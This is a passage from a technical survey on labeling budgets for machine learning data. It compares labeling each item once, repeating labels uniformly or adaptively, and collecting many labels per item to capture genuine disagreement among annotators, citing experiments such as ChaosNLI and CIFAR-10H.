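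On these tasks, single labeling scored highest in almost every condition. The exception was name recognition in news articles with an accuracy of 0.3 and a budget of 4,500 labels, where the score fell from K = 1 to K = 5 and then rose slightly at higher K. Repetition lowered scores most with small budgets, accurate annotators and difficult tasks. With the largest budget for handwritten digits and an accuracy of 0.3, the choice of K made almost no difference.

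Shimizu and Wakabayashi did not test K = 2 to 4, a range that includes the three labels many projects collect, so they could have missed a small advantage for modest repetition. They also tested sentiment classification of film reviews with BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and the results were mostly flat from K = 1 to K = 20. They suggest that such a model learns well from few examples, so the number of items matters less and label quality matters relatively more.

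### Sixty hours of speech

In *Cheap, Fast and Good Enough*, Novotney and Callison-Burch (2010) compared the two strategies on transcripts instead of category labels. They cut recorded telephone conversations into five-second pieces and paid Mechanical Turk workers about $5 per hour of speech to transcribe them. They trained a speech recognition system on the transcripts and measured its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

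The workers' transcripts differed from professional ones in about 23% of words. That figure overstates the harm to training, since some differences were spelling variants or inconsistent ways of writing "um." A system trained on 20 hours of the workers' transcripts had an error rate of 42.0%, compared with 39.5% for one trained on professional transcripts of the same speech.

A budget of 60 hours of transcription covers either 20 hours of speech transcribed three times or 60 hours transcribed once. To make the case for repetition as strong as possible, the researchers compared the three transcripts of each piece with a professional one and kept the closest.

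| Training data | Hours of transcription paid for | Difference from professional transcripts | Error rate of the trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours, one transcript each | 20 | 23% | 42.0% |
| 20 hours, best of three transcripts | 60 | 13% | 40.9% |
| 60 hours, one transcript each | 60 | 24% | 37.6% |

Spending the additional 40 hours of transcription on repeats lowered the system's error rate by 1.1 percentage points, while spending them on new speech lowered it by 4.4. The result for repeats relied on selecting the best of three transcripts, which a real project couldn't do in the same way without also paying for professional transcripts. When the researchers merged the three transcripts with a standard program instead, the difference from professional transcripts fell only from 23% to 21%, so the practical gain from repeats would probably have been less than 1.1 points.

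The result comes from a system trained on 60 hours of conversation, when leading speech recognition systems trained on more than 2,000, so adding data would still have improved its accuracy quickly. But projects with little money are usually in that position. Both designs cost about $300, which would have paid for only two hours of professional transcription at the historical rate of $150 per hour.

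Novotney and Callison-Burch still found a little repetition useful for judging workers. They compared each worker's transcripts with other workers' to estimate how often that worker would differ from professionals. Fifteen repeated pieces were enough to bring the estimate within about five percentage points for three-quarters of workers. A small shared sample may therefore be enough to find the worst workers.

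### More search queries or more passages per query

In a related comparison from work on search, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find passages relevant to a query in a large collection (*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*). They used about 400,000 training queries from MS MARCO, a data set of real Bing search queries. A large language model labeled an average of 6.5 passages per query as relevant.

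The researchers held the number of relevant passages fixed and varied how many came from each query. One score for the trained models was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results. The other was recall, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 1,000 results.

| Share of queries used | Relevant passages per query | Score for the top ten | Recall in the top 1,000 |
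|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 29.83 | 93.60 |
| 50% | 2 | 29.50 | 93.80 |
| 33.3% | 3 | 27.81 | 93.65 |
| 25% | 4 | 26.57 | 93.67 |

Using more queries improved the top results and made little difference to recall. Going from one passage per query to two lost only 0.33 points, while going from two to three lost 1.69. Labeling up to four passages for every query raised the scores to 30.57 and 94.82 but required many more labels. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend spending expensive human labels on more queries, and adding passages per query as well when a language model can supply labels cheaply.

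These extra labels differ from the repeated judgments in the other experiments. Each item is a pair of one query and one passage, so a second relevant passage for the same query is a new item, and its label can't show that the first judgment was wrong. Every row of the table has one label per item (K = 1), and the rows differ only in how varied the items are. The results support the claim that variety is valuable, but they don't test whether a model can correct label errors by pooling similar items.

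The design also favored labeling more queries in two ways. The language model listed passages from most to least useful, so each additional passage for a query tended to be a weaker example. And the researchers counted only relevant passages toward the budget, although labeling a new query and finding another passage for an old one may take different amounts of work.

### What single labeling requires

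Khetan and colleagues' algorithm needs to know who gave each label. A project that kept the labels but discarded the annotators' identities can't use it and must rely on ordinary training to average out the errors. Recording an anonymous number for each annotator takes almost no effort, so this is mainly a problem for existing data sets.

It is harder to ensure that each annotator labels enough items. In the ImageNet test, each simulated annotator gave about 1,200 labels, but a full confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries. Khetan and colleagues made estimation possible by having the simulated annotators confuse each image with only a few other classes. Real crowd workers often give far fewer labels. In the speech experiment, the average worker transcribed 30 pieces. A worker who labels 30 images in ten classes provides only about three images for estimating each row of the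 matrix. Even a single accuracy figure for that worker would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough to identify a random guesser but too large to distinguish an accuracy of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

Describing annotators in more detail requires still more data. Khetan and colleagues leave out item difficulty, and with one label per item it is hard to tell a difficult item from a careless annotator. Item response models, which come from educational testing, are designed to estimate both item difficulty and annotator reliability. In experiments with such models, *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) found gains only when there were enough labels per item.

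The model's provisional answers can also be systematically wrong. If most annotators take sarcastic comments literally, the first model will learn to do the same, and the algorithm will lower its rating of the few who recognize the sarcasm.

Finally, single labeling needs plenty of items. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) recommends it when the budget is fixed and data are unlimited, but prefers several labels per item when data are limited. Khetan and colleagues' fixed-budget tests all had enough images to spend the entire budget on one label per image, so they don't show what a project should do with money left over after labeling everything once.

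Labeling new items can also lose most of its benefit while unlabeled items remain. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) measured how an image classifier improved as its training set grew from 5% of the available labels to all of them. The first doubling raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and the last by 0.8. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of training models to locate objects in images, additional data soon stopped helping much on one of two data sets. The paper suggests that repeated labels might be more useful there, if the training method can use them.

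## The case for choosing item by item which labels to repeat

Labeling every item once leaves many errors uncorrected, while labeling every item three times spends money checking many answers that were already right. Adaptive relabeling adds extra labels only to items where they seem likely to change something. A second label is worth most when the first is probably wrong and the error would affect the trained model.

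Using the same K for every item wastes some labels. In a three-label majority vote, the third label cannot change the result if the first two agree. At p = 0.7, the first two agree on 58% of items, so a project that requests a third label only after a disagreement needs an average of 2.42 labels per item. Accuracy stays at 78.4%, but 12,000 labels cover about 4,960 items instead of 4,000.

Larger savings require a way to rank items by how much another label would help.

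### Why the most divided items are a poor choice

An obvious rule is to relabel the items with the most evenly split votes. Ipeirotis and colleagues tested this rule using entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest (1 bit) for an even split between two answers.

Suppose annotators who are right 60% of the time give an item 600 positive labels and 400 negative ones. The entropy of these labels is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum. But such annotators would be expected to produce that split if the true answer were positive, so the majority answer is practically certain and another label would be wasted.

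An item with three positive labels and no negative ones has zero entropy, so under this rule it gets no more labels as long as other items have divided votes. But at p = 0.6, 23% of unanimous trios are wrong. Adding one imaginary vote to each side, a common correction for small samples, raises the trio's entropy only to 0.72, so the item with 1,000 labels still comes first.

In a simulation at p = 0.6, the entropy rule improved the labels faster than equal relabeling at first, then fell behind. It spent most of the budget relabeling a small set of items many times.

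### A score that depends on the number of votes

Ipeirotis and colleagues replaced entropy with a score that takes account of both the split and the number of votes. They treat the chance x that a label on the item is positive as unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After a positive and b negative labels, x follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. If positive labels are in the majority, then

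score = probability that x is below 0.5

For a negative majority, the score is the probability that x is above 0.5. Either way, it is the probability that labeling the item indefinitely would reverse the current majority.

The score also equals the probability that a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at least a + 1 heads. For two votes against one, this is the probability of at least three heads in four tosses, which is 5/16 = 0.3125. For three votes against none, it is the probability of four heads in four tosses, which is 1/16 = 0.0625.

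| Votes | Entropy (bits) | Beta score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.3125 |
| 3–0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 60–40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 600–400 | 0.97 | less than 0.000000001 |

A project that uses the Beta score will therefore relabel the item with three unanimous labels once it has settled the more doubtful items, but it won't relabel the item with 1,000 labels. The score ranks items sensibly even if the project doesn't know p, but it isn't the probability of an error, which depends on p. A 2–1 majority is wrong 40% of the time at p = 0.6 and 20% at p = 0.8.

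Unanimous votes are weaker evidence when they favor a rare answer, so Ipeirotis and colleagues also developed a version of the score that accounts for how common each answer is. For three positive votes, it puts the chance of error at 4.8% when half of all items are positive and 31% when only one in ten is. In simulations with such rare positives, this version separated right from wrong answers much better than the simple score. The two performed alike when answers were balanced.

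### Using a model to find suspicious labels

A score based on one item's votes ignores the labels on similar items. To use them, Ipeirotis and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the current labels and averaged the trees' predictions:

model score = 0.5 − |average probability of a positive answer − 0.5|

The researchers applied the trees to the same items used to train them. The score is highest when the average prediction is 0.5. A wrong label often conflicts with the labels of similar items, which makes the predictions around it less certain.

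Two variants confirmed this explanation on the mushroom data. One used trees that hadn't been trained on the item in question, and the other used trees trained on perfect labels. Both were much less effective at choosing items to relabel. The trees trained on perfect labels kept selecting the same few difficult items, whether or not those items were mislabeled.

The researchers then combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so an item ranks high only if both its votes and the model's predictions leave its label uncertain. The table gives the average AUC on the eight data sets at p = 0.6, where every item started with three labels.

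| How the project chose items to relabel | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| All items equally | 0.770 |
| Beta score | 0.789 |
| Model score | 0.809 |
| Beta and model scores combined | 0.823 |

The combined score beat equal relabeling on all eight data sets. The model score alone was less dependable. It reached 0.611 in predicting the outcome of tic-tac-toe games, compared with 0.625 for equal relabeling.

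These gains came from experiments with simulated, independent errors. The experiments tested only how to choose which old item to relabel, and Ipeirotis and colleagues left the comparison between relabeling an old item and buying a new one for future work.

### How far would a label change the model?

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) compared relabeling an item with labeling a new one in *Re-Active Learning*. They started from active learning, which often requests a label for the item with the least certain prediction. This rule can get stuck if it may also choose items that already have labels. An item near the boundary between two answers may keep an uncertain prediction even after several people agree on its label. Another label leaves the majority answer unchanged, so retraining produces the same model and the rule selects the same item again.

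Their alternative, impact sampling, measures how far a label would change the model:

1. Train the model on the current labels.
2. For each candidate item, old or new, retrain the model twice, once as if the next label were positive and once as if it were negative.
3. Count how many predictions on a sample of items change in each case.
4. Buy a label for the item with the greatest impact.

Lin and colleagues made two adjustments for noisy labels. A poor model can be badly wrong about which label is likely to come next, so they used the larger of the changes that the two possible labels would cause, instead of an average weighted by the model's predictions. They also allowed for cases in which one more label can't reverse the majority. If an item has two positive votes and no negative ones, reversing the majority would take three negative votes, so the program calculates the effect of the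 reversal and divides it by three.

In the main test, the researchers generated 250 artificial data sets, made 25% of the labels wrong, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) with a budget of 1,000 labels. With 90 attributes per item, impact sampling produced significantly more accurate models than active learning without relabeling. With 10 attributes, the task was so easy that all methods performed about equally.

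Results with human labels were mixed. Impact sampling significantly improved recognition of sentences that state where someone was born, in a test on 2,000 sentences with ten Mechanical Turk labels each. The difference was not significant on 3,937 galaxy images labeled by volunteers. The paper reports its gains as learning curves and significance tests, and does not give a summary figure for the labels saved.

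Lin and colleagues also tested simpler rules that allow a fixed maximum number of labels per item and stop once a majority is certain. On the artificial data with 90 attributes, the best of these allowed up to five labels and stopped when three agreed. The best maximum changed with the number of attributes and was difficult to predict, so a project may not know which maximum to use.

### ActiveLab

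Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, a paper from the data-quality company Cleanlab, proposed a score that doesn't require retraining the model for every candidate. It estimates how likely the current best answer to an item is to be right. The estimate is a weighted average of up to three parts:

- the model's probability for that answer
- a probability based on each label the item already has
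- a uniform guess, which gives every possible answer the same probability

More reliable annotators get more weight, and so does a more accurate model. A new item has no labels, so its score depends only on the model's prediction and the uniform guess. The items with the lowest scores get the next labels.

Suppose a question has two answers, a typical annotator is right 80% of the time, and the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9. If all parts of the score have equal weight, a new item scores (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70. An item with one label scores 0.73 if the label matches the model's prediction and 0.53 if it contradicts it. ActiveLab starts with the lowest score, so it would recheck the contradicted label first, then label the new item.

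For ActiveLab, Goh and Mueller used predictions from models that had not been trained on the item in question, whereas Ipeirotis and colleagues got their best results from models that had. The difference makes sense because ActiveLab, like Khetan and colleagues' algorithm, compares predictions with labels, and this comparison fails if the model has memorized the labels.

Tests of ActiveLab used a robot's sensor readings, with simulated annotators who were wrong 15% of the time, and photographs with real human labels. They started with 500 labeled readings and 1,000 labeled photographs, and collected 100 or 500 labels per round. ActiveLab produced more accurate models than random selection and several standard active learning rules. The gains are shown as curves averaged over five runs.

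In another experiment, Goh and Mueller varied the label error rate on the robot data. ActiveLab with relabeling did at least as well as active learning that labeled only new items at every error rate, and its advantage grew as labels became less accurate. They concluded that relabeling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

Goh and Mueller note that their result contradicts *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014), in which Lin, Mausam and Weld argued that single noisy labels often train better classifiers. Both results can be right, because the 2014 study spread repeated labels evenly, while ActiveLab chose which items to relabel. But Goh and Mueller used different selection rules for relabeling and single labeling, so relabeling may not account for the whole difference. They also didn't test single labeling with Khetan and colleagues' method of rating annotators.

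### One round of checking

Chen and colleagues tried a version that is easier to organize. They labeled 10,000 items once and trained a model on them, stopping before it could memorize wrong labels. They then selected the 1,000 items whose labels fit the model's predictions worst, as measured by the training loss, and collected two more labels for each, for a total of 12,000 labels. Finally, they continued training with the corrected labels.

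The table compares this design with the two uniform designs and with the best single-label method designed to correct for errors during training. Scores are averages over the language models tested.

| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 rechecked | Best single-label method with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive statements | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
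| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| Finding answers in news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 28.6 |

Labeling every item three times gave the lowest score for every combination of task and model. Rechecking suspicious items beat that design by 1.2 to 2.3 points, but it beat single labeling by only 0.1 to 0.7. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on finding answers. The evidence against labeling every item three times is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rechecking is better than single labeling.

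The choice of items clearly mattered. When the researchers instead rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen items with one of the models, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points, to below those of single labeling on all four tasks.

In the sentiment data, 57% of the labels that the loss rule selected were wrong. One was "I always order 'to-go,'" which an annotator had marked as having mixed sentiment. Another rule selected labels based on consistently low confidence during training, and only 19% of those were wrong. In a later test on the same task, labeling 8,000 items and rechecking 2,000 worked better than the original split. With artificially generated errors, however, the loss rule scored 56.5 and single labeling 56.6, so the advantage depended on the kind of error.

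### Stopping when an answer is certain enough

A project can also decide when to stop labeling an item without training a model on the data. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya, 2024), from the computer vision company Groundlight, describes a method that assumes each annotator's accuracy is already known. After each label, the project uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the leading answer is right. It stops when that probability passes a threshold or when the item has five labels.

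For a question with two equally common answers, each label multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p / (1 − p), where p is the annotator's accuracy. Two agreeing labels at p = 0.9 give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988, which passes a threshold of 0.95. At p = 0.7, two agreeing labels give a probability of only 0.845, and passing the threshold takes four agreeing labels.

Kumar and colleagues simulated ten annotators with a budget of 15,000 labels. They compared their item-by-item rule with a majority vote of five labels per item, which covered 3,000 items. When annotators' accuracies ranged from 0.8 to 1, the rule labeled 4,517 items with an error rate of 0.83%, compared with 0.86% for the majority vote. When accuracies ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, the rule labeled 3,690 items with an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 10.4% for the majority vote.

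They also simulated a collection of 5,000 items with the same budget, where the next label always went to the least certain item. Measuring certainty with their probabilities left 0.29% of answers wrong. Using vote shares instead left 2.64% wrong, because an item with only one label has a vote share of 100% and looks completely certain. The entropy rule wrongly treats three unanimous labels as certain in the same way.

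The benefit to trained models was less consistent. Kumar and colleagues used 1,050 video frames of a worker drilling wooden blocks, simulated annotators, and budgets of 250 to 4,000 labels. Their rule produced better classifiers than majority voting when annotators were accurate and the budget was small. The advantage disappeared when annotators were less accurate or the budget was large enough to label most frames by majority vote. The study didn't compare the rule with single labeling, and the budget didn't count the labels used to measure the annotators' accuracy.

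### When a language model supplies the first label

Many projects now have a language model label everything and send doubtful cases to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of combining human and machine labels. This approach saves more than the methods above because the first label costs so little.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on six data sets covering images, text and questions about medical scans. One model labeled every item, and a second model, the critic, estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed the items whose labels the critic rated most likely to be wrong, until the budget ran out. GPT-4o was the most accurate annotator on most of the data sets, so the researchers used its labels to compare critics from six model families.

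A critic's efficiency here is the share of errors corrected, averaged over all review budgets from no items to all of them. Reviewing items at random would score 0.5. The best critic was usually a different model from the annotator, though GPT-4o did nearly as well when it checked its own labels. Critics that reasoned step by step were up to 22% more efficient than critics that only gave a number.

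The researchers then trained smaller models on the partly corrected labels, using a loss adjusted for how the items had been selected. On most data sets, these models came within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, with up to 90% less human work.

The study treats the human label as correct, so it shows how to decide which items need a human label but not which need a second one. The same kind of critic could check people's first labels, but the experiments don't test this. Many annotation projects would need that test before using the result to choose K.

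### When the scores are wrong

Adaptive relabeling depends on scores computed from the same imperfect labels it is meant to improve. If the early model is poor, the extra labels may go to the wrong items. The weak result on tic-tac-toe and the selection rule with 19% precision show that this happens in practice.

Language models can be confidently wrong too. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model assigned a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of items in a task about empathy, but only 38% of those labels were right. A project that sent only low-confidence items to people would have missed most of the errors. On figurative language, however, 97.5% of the confident labels were right.

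Advocates have several partial remedies. Chen and colleagues spent five-sixths of their budget before relying on the model. Ipeirotis and colleagues combined the model's score with the votes, and Goh and Mueller adjusted the model's probabilities to match the labels observed so far. A project can also check a small random sample of the items rated safe by the score, which would have exposed the problem on the empathy task. *Double Triangle Annotation* uses agreement between independent models instead of one model's confidence. It also warns that people who see a machine's label tend to defer to it, which is a reason to hide that label from the reviewer.

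### Items that never settle

An ambiguous item can use up a large part of the budget. If careful readers are evenly split, the item's Beta score stays close to its maximum however many labels the project buys. If they split 60 to 40, the item needs about 60 labels before its score falls below that of an item with three matching labels.

Goh and Mueller argue that ActiveLab avoids this problem by accounting for how little another label adds to an item with many conflicting labels. Their formula doesn't fully support the claim. With the equal weights used in the earlier example, an item with five votes on each side still scores 0.53, so it would get an eleventh label before a new item with a score of 0.70 got its first.

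A maximum number of labels per item, such as the five in Kumar and colleagues' rule, is simpler and more reliable. It limits the waste but still collects five labels for each ambiguous item, which may have no single right answer. Researchers who consider disagreement informative would want those labels, but they would also want several for items that look settled.

### Selected items are not a random sample

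If a project favors difficult items, the average over its labeled data no longer represents the whole collection. The selection also suits the model that guided it, so a different model trained later might have learned more from the neglected items.

This problem mainly affects the choice of new items, because relabeling an old item changes its answer but leaves it in the data set. Chen and colleagues also found that items selected by a large model were nearly as useful for training a smaller one. The smaller model scored between 0.5 points lower and 0.1 points higher than when it selected the items itself.

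Estimates of annotator accuracy can be biased even when the items are a random sample. ActiveLab estimates reliability only from items with more than one label. If most of those items were relabeled because they looked doubtful, annotators will seem less reliable than they are on ordinary items.

Statisticians usually correct for selection by choosing items at random with known, unequal probabilities and weighting them to compensate, so an item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one that was sure to be selected. But Ipeirotis and colleagues found that choosing items with probability proportional to their scores worked significantly worse than always taking the highest score. Items whose labels were already nearly certain were so numerous that they used up much of the budget, even though each had only a small chance of selection. A project that also needs unbiased averages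 may do better to set aside a random sample for that purpose.

### The cost of working in rounds

A project with a uniform design can send out all its items at once, while one that relabels adaptively has to wait for labels, recalculate scores and find annotators who are still available. In the test on birthplace sentences, impact sampling took more than seven hours to choose 1,000 labels. That is about 26 seconds per label, roughly as long as a person would need to give one. Chen and colleagues estimated that retraining a large language model after each of 12,000 labels would take more than 30 years.

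Larger batches reduce the delay, but the scores for the last labels in a batch are then based on older information. Chen and colleagues' method needs only one pause between two rounds of labeling. Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree needs no model, and an annotation platform can apply this rule automatically while other items are still coming in.

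## The case for many labels when annotators have reasons to disagree

The designs compared so far assume that each item has one right answer and that disagreement makes it harder to find. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that this assumption often fails, because people also disagree when a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. She called this human label variation and argued that it affects how projects collect data, train models and test them. On this view, a majority vote discards information that the model should learn.

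When annotators have reasons to disagree, collecting several labels per item serves a different purpose, which is to measure how people's judgments are split. More labels make that measurement more precise but don't remove the disagreement.

### One item, two readings

In natural language inference (NLI), annotators read a description and decide whether a second sentence is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One item pairs a description of a person "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" at sunrise with the statement that the person is falling to safety. Three of the first five labels were entailment and two were neutral, so entailment became the official answer. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked 100 more people, who split evenly between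 entailment and neutral.

Both answers are defensible. Someone under an open parachute is usually coming down to a safe landing, but may also be paragliding for fun, with no danger to escape.

If readers divide evenly between entailment and neutral, a majority vote of five would be equally likely to produce either label, and the model would learn the result as if it were certain. A soft label of 0.5 for each of these two labels would train the model to predict the even split and give contradiction almost no probability.

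In another item, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and annotators must judge whether she is listening to music. The first five labels again favored entailment by three to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Five labels could not distinguish an item that divides readers evenly from one on which nearly everyone agrees.

### A hundred labels per item

Both examples come from ChaosNLI, a data set for which Nie and colleagues collected 100 Mechanical Turk labels for each of 4,645 items, 464,500 in total. They took 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, two widely used NLI collections. The other 1,532 came from a related task in which annotators choose the event that better explains how a story developed.

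The researchers could not use agreement to judge the quality of the work, because they wanted to measure disagreement. They first found items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators agreed. New annotators had to pass a test on five of these, and about 40% of candidates for the NLI tasks failed. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check of the same kind.

The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the story items. These rates don't apply to NLI data in general, because Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items with an original vote of three to two. The changed labels made up 3.8% of the full SNLI collection and 5.1% of the full MNLI collection. The selection also missed some ambiguous items, because even when readers in general are evenly divided on an item, a group of five will split four to one or five to nothing 37.5%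 of the time.

To test whether the divisions were stable, the researchers collected another 100 labels from different people on 200 items from each source. They compared the two groups using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, compared with more than 0.2 for the best language models tested. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), they found that disagreement persisted as they added annotators and that noise around a single true label could not explain it.

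Stability alone doesn't prove that every answer is legitimate. If 7% of readers misread a sentence, about 7% of the next hundred will probably misread it too. The hidden checks give a better idea of how much disagreement comes from mistakes. Annotators eventually got about 92% of them right, so mistakes could account for all seven votes for entailment on the headphones item, but not plausibly for 50 votes out of 100 on the parachute item.

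### Fifty labels per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested whether such distributions make better training data. They collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an average of 51 per image, and named the dataset CIFAR-10H. Each participant sorted 200 images into ten classes for $1.50, so wages totaled about $3,900.

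The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network on 9,000 images at a time, once with the official labels and once with soft labels. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 images and on images that differed more from the training data, such as zebras in place of horses. They measured accuracy and cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives the right answer less probability. The table shows averages over the eight networks.

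| Test images | Measure | Official labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Least similar images | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Least similar images | Cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy improved slightly, but the probabilities improved considerably. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This improved their calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. Their second choice also agreed with people's second choice about 5 percentage points more often.

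Peterson and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to make a network fail. Under a simple one-step attack, soft labels cut cross-entropy roughly in half and raised accuracy for five of the eight networks, in one case from 17% to 29%. A stronger attack that adjusted the image repeatedly reduced accuracy to 0% with official labels and 1% with soft labels, so soft labels were not an effective defense on their own.

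CIFAR-10H is weaker evidence for Plank's position than for soft labels. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, but each has a right answer, and a blurred photo of a cat should be labeled "cat" even if a third of people call it a dog. The distribution of labels describes how clearly the image shows its subject, which is useful for training.

The experiment also did not hold the labeling budget fixed. Soft labels for 9,000 images required about 460,000 judgments, and both versions of each network used the same images. If unlabeled images were free, the same money would have paid for one label on each of about 460,000 images. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty, so a project could save money by collecting many labels only for those.

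### One random label has the same expected loss

Advocates of single labeling can accept that people legitimately disagree and still label each item once. Their argument starts with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training. For one item it is

loss = −(the sum, over possible answers k, of share of k in the label × log of the model's probability for k)

A soft label gives each class its share of the votes, so with a single label, one class has a share of 1 and the others have 0. The loss is linear in these shares, so averaging the labels before computing the loss gives the same result as computing the loss for each label and averaging the losses.

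Suppose a model gives the parachute item a probability of 0.7 for entailment and 0.3 for neutral. The loss is 0.357 if the label is entailment and 1.204 if it is neutral. A randomly chosen reader is equally likely to give either label, so the expected loss is 0.780, the same as the loss on the soft label. The two losses are equal for every other prediction too, so both are lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Squared error works the same way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

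Majority voting doesn't have this property. If 60% of readers favor one answer, a single random label gives that answer 60% of the time. A majority of five gives it 68.3% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel gives it almost always. One random label per item is therefore better than a majority of five for learning how people divide.

Single labels also cover more items for the same budget. Suppose a model must learn the average share of entailment votes in a group of similar items, the average is 0.5, and individual items vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a budget of 1,000 labels, labeling 1,000 items once each gives a standard error of 0.016. Labeling ten items 100 times each gives 0.065, because ten items may not be typical of the group.

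Peterson and colleagues' theory also supports this. They conclude that training labels are best sampled from the distribution of human answers, and one label from a random annotator is such a sample. They also trained networks on single labels, drawing a new one from an image's distribution each time the image came up in training. The table shows the result for one network, VGG, after initial training on 50,000 ordinary images. Lower cross-entropy means a better match to the human answers on images held out from training.

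| Labels in the final stage of training | Cross-entropy with human answers |
|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.54 |
| One average distribution for each of the ten classes | 0.42 |
| A distribution for each image | 0.34 |
| A new random label at each pass | 0.35 |

Randomly drawn labels worked almost as well as full distributions. The experiment needed about 51 judgments per image to supply the new draws, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test a project that collects only one. The second row is more encouraging for such a project, because ten class averages produced 60% of the improvement. A project that knows the official classes could estimate those averages from one judgment per image by counting, for example, how often people call a cat a dog.

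The argument requires each label to come from a random member of the group whose views the model should learn. If a project sends all the sarcastic comments to one annotator, the model will learn that person's opinion of sarcasm.

### What single labels leave out

The equality between single and soft labels holds on average, and a project that needs the distribution for one particular item can't rely on averages. With K random labels and a true share h, the standard error of the measured share is

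standard error = √(h × (1 − h) / K)

If the true share of annotators who favor an answer is 0.6, the standard error of the observed share is 0.49 with one label, 0.22 with five and 0.05 with 100. Five labels can't reliably show which answer is more popular, let alone by how much. A website that wants to flag individual comments as controversial would need many labels on each one, or a model that accurately predicts how annotators would split.

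Single labels can also hide whether readers disagree about individual items. Suppose half the labels in a group of similar items are entailment and half are neutral. Every item may divide readers evenly, or half the items may be clear cases of entailment and the other half clear cases of neutral. Two labels per item would distinguish these possibilities, because two readers would agree 50% of the time in the first case and always in the second. With single labels, the model has to find features of the text that separate the clear entailment items from the clear neutral ones. If it finds none, it will predict an even split for all of them.

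A model can also memorize single labels, because training usually passes over the same data several times and each label stays the same. If the parachute item happens to be labeled entailment, a flexible model can reduce its loss on that item toward zero by predicting entailment with near certainty. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true division among annotators, so memorizing the label does no harm. Single labels therefore work best when the model learns from groups of similar items and training stops before it can memorize each one.

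### Moving 5,000 labels to 500 items

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, compared the two designs under a fixed budget of 150,000 NLI labels. One training set had 150,000 items with one label each. The other had 145,000 items with one label each and 500 with ten. The second set used 3.3% of the labels on the ten-label items and had 4,500 fewer items overall.

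The researchers trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and tested it on 500 ChaosNLI items from MNLI. The table shows how far the model's probabilities were from the human distribution, measured by KL divergence (zero is a perfect match), and how often its top answer matched the majority of the 100 labels.

| Training data | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 items, one label each | 0.572 | 57.8% |
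| Mixed design, all items shuffled together | 0.370 | 58.4% |
| Mixed design, ten-label items repeated more often | 0.293 | 61.0% |
| Mixed design, ten-label items last | 0.216 | 64.6% |

The ten-label items came from ChaosNLI, like the test items, while the single-label items came from ordinary training data. Finishing with 500 ChaosNLI items therefore gave the model practice on the kind of ambiguous item used in the test, with labels from the same pool of annotators. This may be why the order of training mattered so much, and why the gain from finishing with these items looks large for such a small change in spending. A control with single labels on other ChaosNLI items would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

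The original NLI labels also don't fully meet the conditions of the linearity argument. People wrote many of the sentences to fit a label (entailment, contradiction or neutral), so the original label can reflect the writer's intention instead of a random reader's judgment.

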